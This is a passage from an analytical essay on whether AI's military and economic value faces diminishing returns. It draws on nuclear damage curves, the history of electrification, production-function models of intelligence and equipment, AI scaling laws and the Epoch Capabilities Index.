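The curve is much flatter for industry than for deaths. Between 400 and 1,600 warheads, the elasticity is about 0.06 for industry and about 0.4 for deaths, which rise from 68 million to 118 million. Calling 400 warheads enough therefore required assuming that a government undeterred by 68 million deaths would not be deterred by 118 million either. That assumption seems safe, but it is about Soviet leaders rather than a property of the weapons.

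A flat curve also makes defence harder. If a defence stops half of 400 warheads, the share of Soviet industry destroyed falls only from 74 to 65 per cent. Stopping three-quarters of them would be extraordinary, yet half of the industry would still be destroyed. Because extra warheads add little damage once an arsenal is large, the defender gains little from shooting down the first few hundred.

Critics have questioned the precision of these numbers. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, later described assured destruction as "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. In a paper on the Brookings website (2012), the strategist Keith Payne objected that such formulas give a very hard question a comforting appearance of mathematical certainty. The thresholds also changed, and by the time Enthoven and Smith wrote, officials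 were content with destroying half of Soviet industry instead of two-thirds. None of this changes the shape of the curve, which results from a country having only a few large cities.

Extra weapons could still be worth buying, because the table counts only warheads that arrive, and a government that fears a surprise attack wants many more than that. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, when 400 would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. Where the weapons were based also mattered a great deal. In his 1966 memorandum, he estimated that a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million over ten years on a Minuteman II missile in a fixed silo and $14.2 million on a Polaris submarine. A thousand pounds that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack cost $62 million on the Minuteman and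 $31.8 million on the submarine.

A government that wants to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch also needs more weapons each time the enemy builds some, so for that purpose the curve need not flatten. This helps explain why arsenals grew so far beyond what some officials thought necessary. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?* records that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, believed in 1957 that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. In 2001 the United States and Russia still had more than 14,000 strategic warheads between them. Oelrich thinks the size of the Cold War arsenal owed a lot to habit and politics, and calls it "far more arbitrary than we care to acknowledge".

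Nuclear weapons escaped one part of the historical pattern, since no effective countermeasure to them has emerged. But other states copied them, and as a means of destroying cities they have some of the steepest diminishing returns of any weapon.

### Technologies that spread slowly

An invention can also avoid countermeasures by helping its owner without acting on the enemy. John Harrison's marine chronometer, tested on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761, let ships work out their longitude, and no enemy could stop it from keeping time. But chronometers were so expensive that the Royal Navy took about sixty years to issue them throughout the fleet. The telegraph spread faster and did more, helping Prussia mobilise quickly and defeat France in 1870, although the French had telegraphs too.

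Ding and Dafoe have turned observations of this kind into a theory about general-purpose technologies. It makes three claims about how such a technology changes military power:

- The effects are broad. They come from many modest improvements across an armed force and not from one decisive weapon.
- Much of the effect is indirect, because the technology makes civilian industry more productive and industry then makes more and better weapons.
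- The largest effects arrive after decades, since they depend on other inventions, new skills and changes in organisation.

From these claims they derive the *industrial dependency hypothesis*, that a strong civilian industry gives an advantage. Buying a few dynamos, or even mastering one clever electrical weapon, is not enough to gain that advantage.

### Electricity as a test

Practical dynamos appeared in the early 1870s and the steam turbine generator in 1884. French troops used searchlights against the Prussians during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. The Royal Navy began firing guns electrically at about the same time, and by 1914 around half the ships in its battle fleet could each aim and fire all their heavy guns together from one central position. Radio then let commanders coordinate ships that were out of sight of each other.

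Hardly anyone foresaw which uses of electricity would produce the military gains. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer with more than 130 inventions, did as much as anyone to electrify the US Navy, but in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Within ten years navies could barely operate without it. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, did not matter in war until the 1940s, though it relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated in 1888.

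The indirect effects were probably larger, though they are harder to prove. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe attribute part of this increase to cheap electricity. But the British government also put large amounts of money and labour into its factories during the war, and there is no obvious way to separate the two causes. Some economic historians doubt that electrification raised productivity much outside the United States.

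Ding and Dafoe use the submarine as a comparison because it appeared in the same period but had few uses outside war. The dates they give allow a rough check on the claim that general-purpose technologies are slow.

| Technology | Early military use | Widespread use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric gun firing, Royal Navy | Early 1870s | 1914 | About 40 years |
| Radio, Royal Navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
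| Radio, military aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | About 20 years |
| Submarines, leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 years |

Naval radio, one application of electricity, spread about as quickly as the submarine did. Electricity as a whole took longer because its applications arrived one after another, each with its own delay. The theory is more convincing as a claim about when the total effect peaks than as a claim that any particular use will be slow.

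To test the industrial dependency hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compared Russia with Britain. Russia was an early leader in some electrical weapons. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 its forces jammed Japanese naval radio. But it had no leading electrical companies and few trained electricians, and it imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also had too few people who could encrypt messages, so the Germans read their marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia's submarines compared well with foreign ones, which suggests that general backwardness does not fully explain its weakness in military electrical technology.

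The comparison is flawed, as Ding and Dafoe partly acknowledge, because even the submarines they chose as a contrast depended on electrical industry. Russia's submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines and suffered when the war cut off the supply. The Russian defeat at Tannenberg also had other causes, including poor cooperation between the commanders. Electricity is also only one case, and while the evidence fits the theory well enough, it would also fit the simpler view that rich industrial countries tend to be better at most things.

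### What the theory predicts for AI

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and cyber operations than in autonomous weapons, and to have a large effect through manufacturing. They expect it to favour countries with many competent AI engineers over countries with a few brilliant researchers. They also think most forecasts expect AI's effects too soon. They suggest the largest effects may not come until around the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s.

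The date is the weakest part of the prediction, because it depends on which events in the history of electricity one measures between. The Royal Navy was using radio widely 26 years after Hertz's demonstration, and the German air force 50 years after it. If we count from 2012 for AI, those intervals give dates of 2038 and 2062. The interval from the dynamo to the Second World War would give a date in the 2080s.

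### Does AI look more like the bomb or like electricity?

The two analogies imply opposite policies. If AI has a threshold like that of nuclear weapons, a government should concentrate its money and talent in a few closely guarded projects and try to cross the threshold before its rivals. It could stop once it had enough. If AI is like electricity, a crash programme would achieve little. The gains would go to countries that train large numbers of people, keep their armed forces close to civilian industry and give many different units time to work out what AI is good for. Heavy secrecy would slow all of this down.

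Two findings would count against the nuclear analogy. A nuclear bomb could destroy a city without any reform of the army that owned it. If armed forces with the best AI gain little until they have retrained and reorganised, AI has no threshold of the nuclear kind. Nuclear weapons also could not shield their owner's cities from a blast, whereas AI can help defenders directly, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them. If defenders with slightly older models can weaken attacks made with the newest ones, a lead in AI will be worth much less than the nuclear analogy might suggest.

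AI's military effect could, however, arrive more suddenly than the bomb's. The American nuclear monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States built bombs so slowly. Anyone with a trained AI model can copy it in minutes and run as many copies as the available chips allow. A decisive AI system might therefore go from one working example to mass use in weeks, rather than the years the bomb took.

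Unlike electricity, AI can help people adopt it, which may shorten the long delay that has been forecast. General-purpose AI can already write the software that connects it to older equipment, and can teach people to use it. With electricity, people had to redesign factories, write manuals and train electricians at their own pace. Ding and Dafoe wrote in 2021, when adapting a model to a new military task usually took a team of engineers. If one model can do many tasks with little adaptation, a country may need fewer engineers than they supposed. If many unrelated branches of an armed force adopted AI effectively within a few years, that would be strong evidence against their timetable.

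But some of the old delays had little to do with technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Improving the radio would not have removed that objection, because headquarters could still have used it to give them orders. AI that advises headquarters, or takes decisions away from commanders, may provoke the same resistance however well it works.

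AI already resembles electricity in the breadth of its uses, and a technology with so many uses seems unlikely to have a single threshold. The speed of its effects is much less certain. Electricity's overall transformation took decades, but particular applications sometimes gave one side a sudden and important advantage. In 1917 British codebreakers read a German diplomatic telegram that proposed an alliance with Mexico, and its publication helped to bring the United States into the war. A country that waited, or prepared only for gradual change, could miss an advance of that kind. Training a broad base of engineers would help whether breakthroughs were sudden or gradual, while a secret crash programme would help only if there were a threshold to cross.

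## Does AI raise the value of other military inputs?

AI probably makes other military inputs, such as aircraft, ammunition and trained crews, more valuable, but it can still have diminishing returns. Better software increases the value of an extra aircraft. If the number of aircraft stays fixed, however, each further improvement to the software adds less, because it has only the same aircraft to direct.

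### The multiplier argument

Military writers call something a force multiplier if it makes a force more effective without making it larger. People who describe AI as a multiplier of everything claim that it helps armed forces use what they already have, speeds up research on new weapons, and expands production.

In 2020, Clark and Patt complained that the Pentagon treated AI as "a tool rather than a method for using a tool". They disagreed with official advisers who had proposed putting AI under a central body like the one that oversees the US Navy's nuclear reactors, because almost every system would need some AI and different systems would need different kinds. They wanted programme managers to choose AI for a system much as recruiters match people to jobs. They rejected the idea that AI would replace people, and they did not claim that it multiplies everything. But a method for using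 tools is useful only with tools, so their description implies that AI and equipment are complements.

Grossman and Goldman use the term *analytic superiority* for an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and deploying those models in military systems, while stopping the enemy from doing the same. One of their examples is the Tizzy angle, a simple rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to work out what course a fighter should fly to meet a German bomber. It raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude, and it saved several minutes. Britain got this improvement without building more fighters. Further gains were limited, because once fighters are intercepting 90 per cent of bombers, even a perfect rule can add only another 11 per cent to the number of interceptions.

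In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the boldest claims about research and production. He expects *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. In a chapter called *The free world must prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". His historical model is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

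The Gulf War supports his argument less well than he suggests. After inventing better tank sights and guided bombs, the coalition needed years before the war to manufacture them in large numbers and train crews to use them. Biddle, who studied the same war, thought technology alone could not explain the result. A country whose AI designs a superb weapon in a week still has to manufacture it, so the claim about research depends heavily on the claim about production.

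### Two ways to combine intelligence with everything else

Economists use a *production function*, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs, to make arguments like this exact. Let *I* stand for intelligence, *K* for all the other inputs and *Y* for military effectiveness. Set all three to 1 at the start. Two simple formulas give very different forecasts:

- the multiplicative form, *Y* = (*I* × *K*)^0.5, which is the square root of the two inputs multiplied together
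- the harmonic form, *Y* = 2 / (1/*I* + 1/*K*)

In the table, *K* stays at 1 while *I* rises. The *marginal value* of an input is the rate at which effectiveness rises when a force gets slightly more of that input.

| Intelligence (*I*) | Multiplicative: *Y* | Marginal value of *K* | Marginal value of *I* | Harmonic: *Y* | Marginal value of *K* | Marginal value of *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
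| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Intelligence has diminishing returns in both forms. In the multiplicative form, a hundredfold rise in intelligence makes the force only ten times as effective, but effectiveness has no ceiling. In the harmonic form, even unlimited intelligence only doubles effectiveness.

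The harmonic form applies to any real job with two stages that have to happen one after the other. Suppose a missile programme takes ten years, five for design and five for building and testing. If AI makes design ten times faster, that stage takes six months and the programme takes 5.5 years, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI makes design instantaneous, the programme still takes five years, so speeding up design can at most double the programme's speed.

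But the test range has become much more valuable. Before AI, doubling the speed of building and testing would have cut the programme from 10 years to 7.5, making it a third faster. With instant design, the same change cuts it from 5 years to 2.5, making it twice as fast. In the table, the marginal value of *K* rises from 0.5 towards 2 as intelligence grows, while the marginal value of *I* falls almost to zero. So AI may raise the value of everything else and still run into steep diminishing returns itself, because the other inputs have become the bottleneck.

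*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula, without the factor of 2, to AI research. The paper supposes that AI speeds up only one of two processes a lab needs to train a model. The result is a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI starts to improve the other too.

The maximum gain depends on how much of the work is thinking. Instant design would have made the programme ten times as fast if design had taken nine of the ten years, but only 11 per cent faster if it had taken one. This suggests that AI can do far more for software, planning or analysing intelligence reports than for making artillery shells, even if the same model works on all of them.

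The choice of formula can also change which of two rivals is stronger. Suppose one country has an intelligence level (*I*) of 100 and a level of everything else (*K*) of 1, while its rival has an *I* of 10 and a *K* of 2. In the multiplicative form, the country with better AI is about 2.2 times as effective as its rival. In the harmonic form, the rival is about 1.7 times as effective because it has more equipment.

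### How easily can intelligence replace equipment?

The two formulas differ in their *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The elasticity is 1 in the multiplicative form and 0.5 in the harmonic form. Increasing one input alone can raise output only up to a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, but without limit if it is 1 or more.

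Software can sometimes replace hardware in war, as it did in Ukraine's image-locking drones, but it cannot replace a drone's motor, battery or warhead. The multiplicative form would be a fair description if engineers could keep replacing hardware with software.

The exact elasticity matters a lot. These figures extend the two formulas to other values, again with *K* fixed at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | *Y* when *I* is 10 | *Y* when *I* is 100 | Ceiling |
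|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (harmonic) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 (multiplicative) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

At 0.9 there is a ceiling, but it is too high to matter to any planner. Showing that the gains from AI will be small therefore requires knowing roughly how strongly intelligence and equipment complement each other, not just that they do.

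In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into intelligence and effectors, the roboticists' term for things that act on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. They argue that intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but that extra intelligence adds nothing once effectors are working at their physical limits, because there is no waste left to remove. They call this *intelligence saturation*.

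Kording and Marinescu's reasoning about waste is persuasive for equipment that already exists, but less so over longer periods, because intelligence can also be used to invent better effectors. An excavator digs far more than a worker with a spade, however cleverly the worker digs. They also took their elasticity from research on how easily manufacturers swap workers for machines, so it isn't a measurement of AI. They acknowledge that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make substitution easier.

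### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar framework from a much more optimistic starting point. He borrowed the economists' idea that an input helps only if it is what a job lacks. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He proposed applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He called the answer the *marginal returns to intelligence*.

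He asked it about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought five things would limit even these geniuses:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware take time to grow or build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
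- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

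According to Grossman and Goldman, large language models became good at programming partly because the internet is full of code and a computer can easily check whether an answer works. Good data about warfare is much scarcer, which they call a fundamental limitation.

Their preference for a good-enough model over the most advanced one fits the harmonic case, where a force with plenty of intelligence should spend its next dollar on something else. It would fit less well if the best models were much better than others at the steps that hold armies back, such as cleaning bad data or connecting software to old equipment.

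Amodei expected the five limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first, then less as it produced ways around them, such as a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on animals. He also expected AI to help build better AI, but thought diminishing returns to intelligence would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. In the economists' terms, he expected the elasticity of substitution to be low in the short run and higher later. A six-week war would fall within the short run, while a 20-year competition between great powers would leave time for many of the workarounds.

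He also suggested how to recognise a field where intelligence has high returns, and gave biology as an example. A few biologists make a surprising share of the major discoveries, often with little money, and many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR for 25 years before anyone realised they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concluded that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as fast.

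By his test, the decades-old technique in Ukraine's image-locking drones also looks like a case of high returns. But the cameras and processors needed for such drones were far too expensive in the 1970s. An idea that seems late in hindsight may have been impractical until the hardware became affordable, so the gain may not be due to intelligence alone.

### Could AI build the other inputs too?

The analysis so far has held *K* fixed, an assumption that Aschenbrenner disputes. He argues that if AI can design robots and robots can build factories, then *K*, the supposed bottleneck, will grow along with intelligence. The mathematics supports him. If *I* and *K* both rise tenfold, effectiveness rises tenfold in both the harmonic and multiplicative forms, and the ceiling rises too.

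Aschenbrenner explains why this has not happened already. A factory could in principle produce the parts for more factories, but each new factory needs workers. The number of workers hardly grows, so extra machinery eventually brings diminishing returns. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit. He expects the economy to grow by 30 per cent a year or more, and possibly to double several times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term *industrial explosion* for a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial growth.

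For this to happen, robots would have to become good enough at physical work, which Aschenbrenner regards mainly as a software problem that AI researchers could solve. People would have to build the first generation of robots before robots could take over production. The robots would then have to make everything a factory needs, including chips, explosives, machine tools and electrical equipment. If one component still required scarce human specialists, it would become the new bottleneck. The factories would also need raw materials, energy, land and permission to build.

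Aschenbrenner thinks robots might cause "a few years of delay", including time for physical tests and starting production. Energy could take longer, judging by his own figures for data centres. When he wrote, a company might wait a year for chips but much longer for power, land, permits and construction. He calculated that if the trend in computing continued, the largest group of chips for training AI would need about 100 gigawatts by around 2030, more than 20 per cent of American electricity production. In *The free world must prevail*, he wrote that such projects in the United States get stuck in reviews and permits for a decade. China, by contrast, had built roughly as much new generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

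How long *K* remains a bottleneck depends heavily on how fast it grows. The first rate in the table is the average growth of capital in the American economy from 1987 to 2024, which Kording and Marinescu report. The other two are Aschenbrenner's forecasts for the whole economy, applied here to *K*.

| Growth of *K* | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% a year | 21 years | 69 years |
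| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Two doublings a year | 6 months | 20 months |

Robot prices have not yet fallen fast enough to support the faster rates. Kording and Marinescu report that the average industrial robot's price, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing considerably. By their rule of thumb that the price of computing halves every two years, it would have fallen more than 30,000-fold over the same period.

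The average for the whole economy is also a poor guide to what a government can do in an emergency. Britain hugely expanded aircraft production in the First World War without robots, largely by moving people, money and materials out of other uses. A modern government could do something similar with drones, so the supply of a particular weapon might rise much faster than 3.4 per cent a year. It could not expand everything at once this way, because the workers and materials have to be taken from other uses.

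AI could also increase *K* indirectly, well before any factory is fully automated. If better software makes each interceptor more valuable, a government has more reason to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a commercial version of this loop, in which better models bring an AI company more revenue, which it uses to buy more chips. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual firms. They expect the loops that run through the whole economy to work more slowly than AI's effect on AI research.

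Suppose that a country has practically unlimited intelligence and the harmonic form is right. Its effectiveness is then twice its *K* and grows at the same rate as *K*. AI that only gives commanders better advice adds almost nothing, but AI that raises industrial growth by a few percentage points is worth a great deal. Aschenbrenner expects social resistance and regulation to slow the new factories, but suggests that competition might force governments to remove these obstacles to military production. He may be right about the politics, but building the factories would still take time because of physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

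### What do the estimates show?

Economists have tried to measure the elasticity of substitution in the AI industry, where researchers' work is the intelligence and computing power for experiments is the physical input. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so if it can easily replace researchers' work, labs should have bought much more of it per employee.

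They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling. But Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. On this assumption the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

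Reasonable assumptions can therefore put the answer at either extreme. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing one could badly distort their results. Both also co-wrote the 2026 review, which calls their findings inconclusive.

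Other researchers infer the answer from spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research and development costs, and uses a multiplicative formula in which cognitive labour has an exponent of 0.7. If nothing is lost by having many researchers work in parallel, ten times as much cognitive labour would produce about five times as much research effort, and a hundred times as much would produce about 25 times. The 70 per cent share is a reasonable guide to the value of a little more cognitive labour today, but it doesn't show what a hundredfold increase would do. The multiplicative form assumes that the share will stay at 70 per cent, and therefore that research effort has no ceiling, whereas in the harmonic form the share would shrink towards zero.

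The economists Jones and Tonetti assume the opposite. Their model treats the economy as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the slow tasks, or "weak links", hold back the rest. They fitted the model to historical evidence and let AI gradually automate both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and only 19 per cent by 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

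Critics dispute how soon that will be. In the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, the economy grows by 13 per cent a year in 2040. A blogger who heard Jones speak expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will come sooner (*weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. For this to happen in the missile programme, AI would have to take over building and testing before delays in those stages cancelled out the gains from faster design. The two sides disagree mainly about how long each bottleneck will last.

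Evidence from workplaces is consistent with a bottleneck but does not prove one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and figures showing that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The harmonic form would predict a gap like this, because programming is mostly thinking, while most firms also have premises, machines and customers to deal with. But slow adoption would produce the same gap, and so would engineers writing more code than their employers need.

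Kording and Marinescu rely too heavily on such evidence. They cite a survey from late 2024 in which American workers who used generative AI saved 5.4 per cent of their time, or 1.4 per cent averaged across all workers, including non-users. Those users had much weaker models than today's. Kording and Marinescu's evidence on earlier information technology is better because it covers decades. Computers and software added at most one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, while the price of computing was halving every two years. Civilian economies are only a rough guide to armies, though, because enemies try to destroy an army's *K*.

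Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better estimates cheaply by asking their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both doubled. Armed forces could run a similar test in exercises by giving some units better AI, others more ammunition and vehicles, and others both. If the units with both did far better than the separate gains would suggest, intelligence and equipment would be strong complements in that kind of fighting. If better AI alone achieved almost as much as the two together, the bottleneck would be further away than Kording and Marinescu believe.

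## Is AI capability itself showing diminishing returns?

Each extra unit of computing power improves AI models much less than the one before, but the models have kept improving at least as fast from year to year. This is possible because developers have roughly quadrupled the computing power behind their largest models every year. Someone who looks only at how much computing power each gain requires can easily conclude that AI is levelling off, even while the models are improving faster than before.

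### Scaling laws

A large language model learns by predicting the next word of a passage, then adjusting its *parameters*, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make its next prediction slightly better. Researchers measure its errors by the *loss*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual next word. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that the loss falls in a very regular way as developers add parameters, training text or *compute*, the total amount of calculation. These regularities, known as *scaling laws*, persuaded several AI companies to build much larger models.

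In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined the numbers behind OpenAI's charts. In the law for compute, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ord defined accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so doubling accuracy means halving the loss. That requires 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times as much compute, which is about a million times as much.

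| Compute multiplied by | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

By the same charts, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training text or 8,000 times as many parameters. Ord adds that a later study, Chinchilla, found even worse returns to compute.

The figure of 0.05 depends partly on the choice of measure, because the loss is a logarithm. A loss of 6 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between about 400 equally likely words, and a loss of 3 to choosing between about 20. A millionfold increase in compute therefore reduced uncertainty twentyfold, which gives an elasticity of about 0.22. This is about four times Ord's figure, but returns still diminish steeply.

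Progress over time looks much better. Ord cites estimates that compute has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute, which shortens the time needed for a millionfold increase from ten years to between five and six. The loss can therefore fall by about 12 per cent a year, as long as somebody keeps paying for the exponential growth in compute.

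Ord concedes that the real-world impact of AI may scale much better than the technical measures do. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By the scaling law, that should have cut the loss by only a fifth, yet Ord describes a very perceptible leap each time. A small technical gain can have a large practical effect on long tasks. A model that makes a mistake in 4 per cent of steps will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 2 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 13 per cent, and halving it again raises it to 37 per cent.

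For a model's value to rise in proportion to compute, it would have to rise about 20% for each 1% rise in accuracy (an elasticity of 20). Sales suggest that something like this may be happening. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But revenue also grows when more customers hear about a product, so it is an imperfect measure of what the models can do.

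### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Developers train them partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This gave developers two further uses for compute, more reinforcement learning and more *inference*, which is the calculation a model does each time someone uses it.

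Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, used OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from more inference and more reinforcement learning. On AIME, a mathematics exam for very strong high-school students, 100 times as much inference raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

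He then estimated how much reinforcement learning would have to increase to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which came from about 100 times as much ordinary training. Other researchers had estimated that inference would have to increase 1,000-fold for the same benefit. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so he estimated that it would have to increase a millionfold.

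Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap because companies started with so little of it. If it costs 1 per cent as much as ordinary training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and that its rivals were not far behind. A further millionfold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. More inference would still help, but it adds to the cost of every use, whereas a company pays for training once.

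Ord's conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. He relied mostly on OpenAI's charts, from which the company had removed the compute figures, and he called his comparison with GPT generations an educated guess. He also extrapolated from existing techniques, although much past progress came from new ones. Reinforcement learning itself revived progress when ordinary training was becoming too expensive to scale. Another such technique may not follow, but Ord allowed for one in his Forethought essay because people learn to reason without reading the entire internet.

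Inference is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version. The price is per word, so a model that writes more words to solve a problem could still cost more to use.

Models have improved a great deal in the year since Ord wrote. This is consistent with his argument, because he expected one more round of affordable gains and has since said he expects appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026.

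### How to read the Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, sets of problems with known answers. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models can solve nearly all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, an organisation that charts AI trends, the index covers more than fifty benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from the results of models tested on several of them. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the index when it adds models or tests, so older scores can shift by a few points.

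Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI puts the increase at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Epoch's trend line, fitted to the record scores up to June, implied about 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174. The model was about five months ahead of the trend.

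One high score is weak evidence of a further acceleration. The best score had not risen between early June and at least mid-August, when it was two points below the line, and anyone checking the index that summer might have thought progress was stalling.

A straight line on the index doesn't establish whether returns are diminishing, partly because it plots progress against time rather than compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, each 14-point gain takes four times as much compute as the last.

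The scale itself is another reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a formula for a related index of mathematics tests. A model's chance of solving a problem depends on its ability minus the problem's difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)), where *e* is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to an easy problem with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 4.

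| Ability | Chance of solving the easy problem | Chance of solving the hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

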